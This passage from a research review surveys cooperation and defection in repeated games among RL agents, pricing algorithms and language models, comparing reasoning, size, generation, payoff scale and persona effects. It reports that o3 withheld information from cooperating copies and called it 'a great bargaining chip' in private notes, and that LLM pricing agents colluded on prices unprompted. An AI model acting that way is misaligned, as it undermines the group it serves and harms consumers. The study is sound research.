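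Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when agents trained only against another learning agent. It also collapsed when the researchers told agents at the start of each match whom they were facing. Agents that already know whom they are facing have less reason to learn to adapt during a match, and an opponent cannot steer an agent that does not adapt.

The researchers checked this explanation in stages. An agent trained only against the random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and find the best reply within a single match. They then stopped training that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the old one by exploiting the way it adapted. Two extorting agents trained against each other learned to cooperate, as in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues.

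Two limits of these experiments matter for more capable agents. All matches lasted exactly 100 rounds, so an agent using backward induction would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that their small networks behaved as if the game had no end, but a stronger agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one. They also expect the mechanism to work in language models, which have learned from varied material and can adapt to what they read, but they tested only small networks trained on the prisoner's dilemma.

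### Algorithms that set prices

Cooperation can harm others. Two petrol stations earn more if both charge high prices than if both charge low ones, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. The stations face a repeated dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative move, but their customers are better off if both defect. Economists call such cooperation collusion, or tacit collusion if the firms never communicate.

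In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which the competitors were Q-learners that remembered the previous round's prices. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence that they also learned to punish price cuts: when one algorithm cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again. Algorithms without memory also sometimes keep prices high, but nothing then deters a competitor from undercutting them.

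A better learning method can prevent collusion. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price the algorithm charged. According to Kasberger and colleagues, John Asker and colleagues found that in one market, prices quickly fell to the competitive level when the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Replacing the table of estimates with a neural network seems to matter less, since another study that did so found outcomes comparable to Calvano's.

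To compare algorithms with people, Kasberger and colleagues tested Calvano's type of learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is like a market with only two possible prices. Defecting against a cooperator earned 50 points, mutual defection 25 and cooperating against a defector 12. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. With Calvano's standard settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 combinations of reward and discount factor, although the difference was significant in eight.

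The researchers also varied how many rounds the algorithms remembered and how much they explored. With little exploration, an algorithm randomly tried each move in each situation about 20 times on average, and with much exploration about 1,000 times. The table shows the human cooperation rate minus the algorithms' rate, in percentage points, when the discount factor was 0.95, so a negative number means that the algorithms cooperated more.

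| Reward for mutual cooperation | Rounds remembered | Little exploration | Much exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 14 | 44 |
| 32 | 3 | 22 | 32 |
| 48 | 1 | 28 | −4 |
| 48 | 3 | 42 | −12 |

For a given reward, the human cooperation rate is the same in both rows, so the differences between rows and across columns come from the algorithms. With one round of memory, more exploration lowered the algorithms' cooperation by about 30 points when the reward was 32 and raised it by about 31 when the reward was 48. Longer memory lowered their cooperation when they explored little and raised it when they explored a lot. This fits Sandholm and Crites's finding that both long histories and long exploration helped. Across all the settings that Kasberger and colleagues tested, however, memory mattered much less than the reward and the discount factor.

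Win-stay lose-shift was the most common cooperative strategy among algorithms that explored a lot, and it helps explain the effect of exploration. When the reward for mutual cooperation is 32, defecting against this strategy gains 18 points but loses only 7 in the next round. When the reward is 48, defecting gains 2 and loses 23. An algorithm that explores more is more likely to learn whether defecting gains more than it loses. Among algorithms with one round of memory that explored a lot, 92% ended up always defecting when the reward was 32.

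Grim trigger could have sustained cooperation at a reward of 32, but algorithms that trained with a single partner hardly ever learned it. It became common when the researchers regularly gave them new partners from a larger group. Training partners also affected which cooperative strategies agents learned in the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues and of Weis and colleagues.

There is some evidence of collusion in real markets. Bertrand and colleagues report that after pricing algorithms spread among German petrol stations in 2017, profit margins rose only where several competitors used them. If the algorithms had simply been better at predicting demand, a station should have gained from using one even when its competitors did not.

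Language models do not need the long training that Q-learners do. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to their prompts' wording affected how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which firms run by language models decided how much of several products to sell. The firms divided the market by specialising in different products, even though they could not communicate directly.

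## Explicit reasoning in language models

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can work through a decision in words before it acts. Developers now train many models to do this at length. This reasoning could plausibly make the models either more or less cooperative with other players.

In a single round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. A model whose training rewarded considerate answers may cooperate by default, but comparing the four outcomes could lead it to defect. In a repeated game, the same kind of comparison can favour cooperation, because defecting now may lose more points in later rounds than it gains.

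Both predictions can be right, because a self-interested model that reasons well should defect in a single-round game and reciprocate when it expects enough future rounds. A fall in single-round cooperation is therefore weak evidence about cooperation in repeated games, where it matters more whether reasoning helps a model recognise when cooperation is in its interest.

### Single rounds

Li and Shirado (2025) gave GPT-4o a one-round public goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Four players each start with 100 points and either keep them all or put them all into a pot. The pot doubles and every player gets a quarter of it, so a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 from that contribution. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate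 fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%.

In one of these trials, GPT-4o listed its own steps and ended with "ensure self-interest". The instructions had given it no goal, so the written reasoning introduced one as well as a calculation. In a second test, the researchers asked GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again, which lowered the contribution rate by 58%. Part of that drop may come from the request itself, because asking a model to reconsider implies that its first answer was wrong. Making the same request after GPT-4o defects, and measuring how often it switches to cooperating, would show how much.

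The researchers then compared models from four developers, with 100 trials for each model and game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives 200. The table shows how often the models cooperated:

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
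| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the difference varied widely. The OpenAI and Google models went from almost always cooperating to rarely doing so, while Claude's cooperation hardly changed. DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so reasoning is not the only thing that leads a language model to defect.

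The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google were also less willing to give up points to punish a player who had taken from someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. This could weaken cooperation in repeated games, where the threat of punishment sustains it. But the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Claude punished more in some games and less in others.

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people who decided faster contributed more. They note that researchers still dispute how to interpret that finding. The comparison with people also fits recent language models less well, because the models in Tewolde and colleagues' study defected in single rounds even without explicit reasoning.

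Further reasoning can also lead back to cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary version, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model, as a percentage, how similar the other player was to it. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

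In their written reasoning, some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as them, and usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If this probability is b and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 3b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds one third. The models mostly justified their moves by their own payoff, and rarely by the welfare of both players.

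GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. It tended to reason that its choice could not affect the other player's, so defection was still dominant. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is correct. Evidential decision theory treats a player's choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, while causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. So even in a single round, the effect of reasoning can depend on which decision theory a model adopts.

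### Public goods games over several rounds

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play a ten-round public goods game, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Repetition can make contributing worthwhile. If everyone contributes, each player earns 200 points a round. A player who keeps their 100 points while the other three contribute earns 250 that round, but only 100 in each later round if the others respond by never contributing again. Contributing is therefore the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one third.

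Groups made up only of GPT-4o kept contributing at close to the maximum rate and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups made up only of o1 contributed about 20% of the time throughout and earned an average of 740 points. These figures appear to be group totals after subtracting the points players received at the start of each round. The maximum for such a total is 4,000.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, while o1 contributed more. In groups with two copies of each model, the contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

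The researchers did not tell the models in advance that the game would be repeated, to keep them from applying what they had read about repeated games. The first prompt described future interaction as uncertain, and later prompts gave the last round's result and announced another round. The models thus had little of the information on which the argument for reciprocity depends, so these results do not show that o1 understood the value of future rounds and ignored it.

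*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer experiment that gave its models more information. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members of the group. Players also chose between two groups each round, one of which let them spend tokens from a separate allowance to reward or punish other members.

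| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
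| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The four models that contributed the most were not reasoning models. The researchers ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each because of their cost, but most of the other results are averages over five runs.

The opposite pattern appeared within o3-mini, whose average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased. But its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, below the 40 that players would earn if nobody contributed or punished. This is probably because of punishment, since each punishment token takes 1 token from the sender and 3 from the recipient. There was only one run at high effort, so this is weak evidence that more reasoning can raise contributions without making the group better off.

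The game also made reciprocity difficult because the researchers relabeled the players every round. Players could use tokens to reward or punish a particular player within a round, but from one round to the next they could respond only to how the group as a whole had behaved. They may therefore have had little chance to use reasoning that would support cooperation between two long-term partners.

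All the models, including those that are not reasoning models, had to write a justification for each decision. The experiment therefore compares models with different training rather than reasoning with no reasoning. Groups usually mentioned their own payoffs, whether they became more or less cooperative. In the groups that became more cooperative, 92% of the justifications for contributions included cooperative arguments and 0.1% included arguments for free-riding. In the groups that became less cooperative, each kind of argument appeared in 28% of the justifications.

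Some of the generous contributions may be based on a mistake. In one example, Llama 3.3 contributed all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". If all seven players are in the same group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it. Better reasoning would remove this argument for contributing. Llama's other argument, that a large contribution might influence how other players used their rewards and punishments, was sounder.

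o1-mini's response to a higher multiplier suggests that it was not simply calculating carefully either. When the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, contributors lost less on each token and the group gained more, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 to 1.4 tokens. This was also a single run. Describing the game as a community project, without changing the rules, reduced the share of contributions of 5 tokens or less from 69% to 46%.

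### Generous and extortionate opponents

A two-player game with a recognisable opponent is a fairer test of reciprocity. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Celso de Melo and colleagues had models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted opponents, half using a generous zero-determinant strategy and half an extortionate one. The payoffs were 7 for temptation, 5 for reward, 3 for punishment and 2 for being exploited. Before each match, the models were told the opponent's reputation, which could be misleading, and after every round they saw a picture of its facial expression.

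The researchers compared three older models with three reasoning models. The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous opponents and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated in 74.4% of rounds with generous opponents. The paper reports 33.4% for extortionate opponents, but it gives the same number as the average for opponents with a bad reputation. Its other averages imply a figure between about 20% and 26%, so the older models probably cooperated less with extortionate opponents than the paper reports.

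Even with the lower figure, the reasoning models distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of opponent. But the averages for the older generation seem to include data from human participants, who responded much less to the opponent's strategy. Comparing models from the same developer avoids this problem. In the next table, the "effect of strategy" measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in cooperation the opponent's strategy explains after allowing for the other factors. The last column covers only matches with generous opponents.

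| Model | Effect of strategy | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0% |

Only Gemini's responsiveness rose substantially by this measure. The two Claude models also had almost identical overall cooperation rates, at 56.8% and 56.7%. GPT-5.2, however, cooperated more than GPT-4o overall (54.4% compared with 42.9%). A bad reputation affected GPT-5.2 less because it was better at revising a false first impression once it saw how the opponent played.

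The models knew how long the game would last, so their last-round behaviour also tested whether they noticed that no rounds remained. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 matches with generous opponents, as GPT-5 did in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games. Claude 4.6 cooperated in the last round of all 90. Gemini 3 cooperated in 26 of 30 last rounds when the opponent had a good reputation and in 9 of 30 when the opponent had a bad one. All three models can reason at length, but only GPT-5.2 consistently defected to gain the extra 2 points.

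Steady cooperation usually earns the most against an extortionate opponent, so the reasoning models' low cooperation rate with these opponents is not clear evidence of better calculation. The models often played something close to tit-for-tat, which probably reduced their own points as well as the extortioner's. Withholding cooperation could not win better terms, because these scripted opponents never changed their strategies.

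The researchers also had the models play a "harmony game" to check whether they understood the payoffs. In this game, cooperating earns 8 points if the other player cooperates and 7 if not, while the other move earns 7 and 3 in the same cases. Even a selfish player therefore always does better by cooperating. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations suggest that they often copied the opponent or relied on its reputation. The reasoning models cooperated in every round.

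This makes the older models' behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma harder to interpret. A model that mirrors its opponent even when mirroring loses points may look like a reciprocator without having worked out why reciprocity helps. The reasoning models passed this test, so their cooperation with generous opponents is more likely to reflect an understanding of the game.

Training a model to reason does not always have this result. Jung and colleagues tested small models against similar scripted opponents over 30 rounds. The reasoning models put too much weight on immediate payoffs, while the models without reasoning training were often reluctant to retaliate, which left them open to exploitation. In de Melo and colleagues' additional tests, several open models, including some trained to reason, also failed to cooperate fully in the harmony game.

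### When helping is free

In the experiments above, a model that defects may be correctly following its own interest. That explanation does not apply to the information-sharing task of Yadav and colleagues, where an agent loses nothing by helping. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sharing and withholding, and one that follows its instructions would share, but o3 often withheld information. General capability did not predict how groups performed on the task.

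To find out why, the researchers searched the private notes that the models wrote before acting. About 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, and its group reached 99% of the best result when the system sent requests automatically and the agents only had to answer them.

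Bargaining can make sense when others will not help unless they get something in return. Here all ten agents were copies with the same instruction to help the group, so waiting for a reply before sharing mainly caused delays. The notes suggest that o3 treated the task as a trade, even though the task had no market and no reason for one. However, the reasons a model writes down may justify a decision that it reached in another way.

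To test the role of self-interest more directly, the researchers paid senders a bonus worth 10% of a completed task for each piece of information they shared. With the bonus, o3's group completed 100 tasks out of a possible 204 or so, up from 34, but o3 still answered only 69% of requests. Even a purely selfish agent should have answered all of them to earn the bonus, so calculated self-interest cannot explain the requests o3 left unanswered.

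Not every model that withheld information wrote about leverage. When requests were automatic, o3-mini's group did almost as badly as o3's, but only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. Spelling out a procedure (request what you need, send what others request, submit finished tasks) raised o3's output by 83% and o3-mini's by 25%. Some of the failure to help therefore seems to come from how the models understood or carried out the task rather than from a deliberate choice to defect.

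### The same model with more and less reasoning

Comparing a reasoning model with an older one does not isolate the effect of reasoning. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups of models also differ in size, training data, feedback from human raters and safety training. They also required the reasoning models to explain every decision, but did not require this of the older models in the main experiment.

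A better comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only how much it reasons. Several of the studies include one, although not always in a repeated game:

| Model and change | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from direct answers to 15 written steps (Li and Shirado) | Single-round public goods game | Contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off to on (Li and Shirado) | Single-round prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation rate fell from 100% to 96% |
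| o3-mini, low to high effort (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 15-round public goods game | Average contribution rose from 46% to 63% of tokens |
| Reasoning models, default to minimum effort (de Melo and colleagues) | 20-round harmony game | Almost no change |

Both single-round comparisons suggest that explicit reasoning reduces cooperation, consistent with the first argument, but the effect ranges from slight to very large. The 15-round comparison suggests the opposite, but it rests on a single run at high effort. In the harmony game, the three reasoning models almost always cooperated, even at minimum effort. Claude 4.6 stopped cooperating in one match after its opponent had defected four times in a row. Much of the improvement over the older models may therefore come from training rather than from longer thinking about each move.

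Affonso compared standard and thinking versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared DeepSeek V3 with R1, a separate thinking model. In all three pairs, thinking improved strategic depth in games that require players to anticipate others' reasoning. Its effect on cooperation varied by developer and was minimal for Gemini. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3. Li and Shirado found the opposite in single rounds, but the two results need not conflict because Affonso's dilemmas included repeated games.

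In the earlier memory experiments from *The Memory Curse*, Gemma-3-12B's results fit both arguments. When the model reasoned in writing, it rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma if it saw no past rounds, but always cooperated if it saw one. Without written reasoning, it cooperated almost every time in both cases.

De Melo and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the reasoning budget of one fixed model in steps. The prompts would need to state how likely another round is, and the model should play both single rounds and long matches. If reasoning mainly helps the model understand incentives, a larger budget should lower cooperation in single rounds and raise it in long matches with partners who reciprocate. If reasoning mainly makes the model more selfish in the short term, cooperation should fall in both.

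## Size and generation of language models

Most claims that more capable language models defect more come from comparing separate models, rather than from giving one model more time to reason, which leaves its training unchanged. Some researchers compare a large model with a smaller one released at about the same time, and others compare a new model with the one it replaced. The two comparisons give opposite results for OpenAI's smaller models.

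### Twenty-five models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Of the ten games that measured cooperation, four were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three were public goods games, and the others involved sharing a limited resource, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the length and listed every earlier round.

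Average cooperation across the ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in strategic skill. Affonso found no detectable difference between cheap and expensive models in coordination, competition or anticipating other players' reasoning. A very low cooperation rate does not show shrewd play either, because with the usual payoffs, constant defection against tit-for-tat earns less than half as much over ten rounds as steady cooperation.

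The table lists 16 of the models. "Scripts" are fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Models and scripts | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Scripts | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Scripts | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
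| GPT-4o Mini | Models and scripts | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Models and scripts | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Models and scripts | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Scripts | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Models and scripts | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Models and scripts | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.3 | Scripts | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Scripts | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
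| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Models and scripts | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Models and scripts | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Models and scripts | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Scripts | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scripts | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |

### Larger and smaller models

Within most families, the larger models cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the rate rose from 15% for Nano to 38% for Mini and 54% for the full model. But in Google's Gemini 3 family, Flash and the larger Pro cooperated equally often. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training data.

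However, the larger models also had easier opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and scripts, while the nine larger ones played only scripts. After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's opponent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, and had still responded to each move in the same way, it would have cooperated 51% of the time in those rounds instead of 37%. Opus cooperated 68% of the time, so this would close a little under half of the gap. The estimate is rough because scripts like tit-for-tat cooperate more with players who cooperate more, so Opus brought about some of the cooperation it met.

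Differences in opponents cannot explain the gap in cooperation between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini, because Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time even when the other player had just cooperated. But the two models differ in generation as well as size, so the gap cannot be attributed to size alone. GPT-5.3, also a larger model, cooperated less than half as often as GPT-5.4. The best comparisons for size are between Nano and Mini models of the same generation, which faced the same opponents. Mini cooperated more than Nano in both the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generations.

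Even these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. Names like "Nano" and "Opus" refer to products, and a developer may train a cheap model on different data, or towards different goals, than an expensive one. In the Gathering and Wolfpack experiments with reinforcement learning agents, the researchers could enlarge a network and keep everything else the same, but developers do not release commercial language models in pairs that differ only in size.

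### Newer and older models

Affonso's evidence is stronger on generations of small models, because these all faced the same opponents. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, going from 8% in version 2.0 to 28% in 2.5 and 57% in 3. OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative, falling from 50% in GPT-4o to 38% in GPT-4.1 and 6% in GPT-5. (Affonso also describes a 33-fold fall at OpenAI, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller product. From Mini to Mini, the fall is eightfold.)

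Cooperation declined in two different ways across OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 Mini responded to cooperation much as GPT-4o Mini did but was less forgiving, with cooperation after a defection falling from 18% to 6%. GPT-5 Mini mostly stopped rewarding cooperation. Unlike the two earlier Minis, it belongs to a series of models that reason before answering by default, so it differs from them in more than generation.

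Among Google's small models, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after cooperation far more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and it almost never cooperated after a defection. Its higher cooperation rate therefore comes from stronger reciprocity rather than from more unconditional cooperation.

Small models do not reliably represent their whole generation. The full GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds in every match of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, although its Mini and Nano versions hardly cooperated in Affonso's. Cooperation did not decline steadily among OpenAI's larger models either, with rates of 54% for GPT-4.1, 23% for GPT-5.3 and 48% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro against the same scripted opponents, so the upward trend among Google's Flash models did not extend to the newest Pro model. Each series has only three or four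 versions, so one unusual release can create or end a trend.

### Developer, size or reasoning

Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. This conclusion is based on descriptive averages because most developers had too few models in the study for a formal test.

The published rates support only part of this conclusion. Reasoning does seem to matter less, since the three pairs that Affonso used to compare thinking with standard models differ by at most 6 points. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variation in cooperation rates. Whether a model belonged to the group of nine larger models accounts for about 38%, although that figure includes the effect of their easier opponents. The two shares are too close, and depend too much on the study's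 design, to show whether developer or size matters more.

The data rule out a simple link between capability and cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5.3 23%, though both were large, recent models facing the same scripts.

### Three endings

Affonso sorted the models' behaviour near the end of a match into three patterns. Some kept cooperating in the last round, some cooperated until the last round and then defected, and some defected from the start. The table shows how often nine models cooperated in three of the ten rounds.

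| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds, possibly because it kept cooperating with the partners who were still cooperating. Many of the scripts it played had already defected, and it rarely cooperated after a defection. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that these Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit right up to the end, but acknowledges that they may just not apply backward induction.

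Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player protects a good reputation while it is still useful. The Gemini 3 models' written explanations mention trust and reputation through round 9 and turn to defection in round 10.

Last-round defection predates recent models. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, also cooperated about half the time in round 9 and almost never in round 10. Newer models do not always respond more strongly to the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much less cooperative in that round, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did not change.

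### A benchmark of more than 100 models

The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a much wider but less controlled comparison. More than 100 models played a total of about 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemma games against each other. Within a series, larger models defected less than smaller ones, as in most of the model families Affonso studied.

The benchmark is broad enough that the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one developer. However, its 100 models form 4,950 pairs, and each pair met only about twice. That may be enough to estimate how often a model defects overall, but not how it treats a particular opponent.

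A bigger problem is that the benchmark reports how often each model wins, which is a poor measure of success in a repeated dilemma. Tit-for-tat never finishes a match with more points than its opponent, and two players who always cooperate draw. A model trying to beat its opponent also has a reason to defect that a model trying to collect points lacks. Larger models might defect less because they understand the value of future rounds, because they care less about winning, or because they are easier to persuade to accept a draw. GLM-4.5, for example, ranked in the top 15 while mostly cooperating, and it often drew by persuading the other player.

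A low defection rate also doesn't show whether a model would retaliate. Affonso's two columns of responses, after cooperation and after defection, are more informative because they distinguish models that reciprocate from models that cooperate with anyone.

### The same game in different units

Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 20% of its moves across Affonso's ten games. In the prisoner's dilemma of *The Memory Curse*, it cooperated 100% of the time when it did not write out its reasoning, however long a record of play it saw. Llama played only a copy of itself in that game and did not know when it would end, whereas Affonso's games had a known end and varied opponents. It is unclear how much a model's cooperation rate depends on the test.

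Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number. This should have no effect, because the best reply to each strategy stays the same, and so do the equilibria. In the condition for grim trigger, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the multiplier cancels out.

Their game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma set in a criminal interrogation, in which players aimed to minimise their penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten values, from 0.01 to 1,000. Copies of five models played 10,000 matches in five languages. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten scales.

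| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The size of the payoffs affected cooperation in all five models, though not in the same direction. Grok mostly defected when payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as payoffs grew. Grok could therefore rank as the least or the most cooperative of the five, depending on the units. Most of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or below, so a test with ordinary whole-number payoffs avoids most of it, but a test with payoffs in fractions of a dollar might not.

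The prediction of no effect assumes that the models respond only to the stated penalties. The interrogation story stays the same when the numbers shrink, so it might influence the models more at small scales. Models may also process decimals differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues list both explanations, along with differences in training and a distorted imitation of how people respond to higher stakes, but their experiment cannot distinguish among them.

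### Language and persona

Even within one model, the scale mattered about twice as much in some languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. Part of this may be because the five prompts were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward.

Each player in Han and colleagues' experiment also received a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The next table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. A negative number means the "selfish" players cooperated more.

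| Model | Multiplier of 0.1 or less | Multiplier of 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

For Qwen and Grok, the instruction had the opposite effect to the one its wording suggests at every scale, and for Claude and Gemini it did so when the numbers were small. Nobody has established why. The models may have read "cooperative" as describing a suspect who helps the police in an interrogation, but that would not explain why the effect depends on the size of the numbers.

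The format of a persona can matter as much as its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same strategic persona in plain, descriptive and tabular formats. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. This 75-percentage-point difference is larger than the gap between the most and least cooperative models Affonso tested.

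| Largest change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Framing of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Format of the history | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Repeated play between copies helps explain why the effect can be so large. Switching from the plain to the descriptive format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents. The change grew to 75 points when both players were copies with the same persona, where each extra defection could provoke more from the other player. The format also had a larger effect on Claude and Gemini when they played against a copy, but a smaller effect on DeepSeek.

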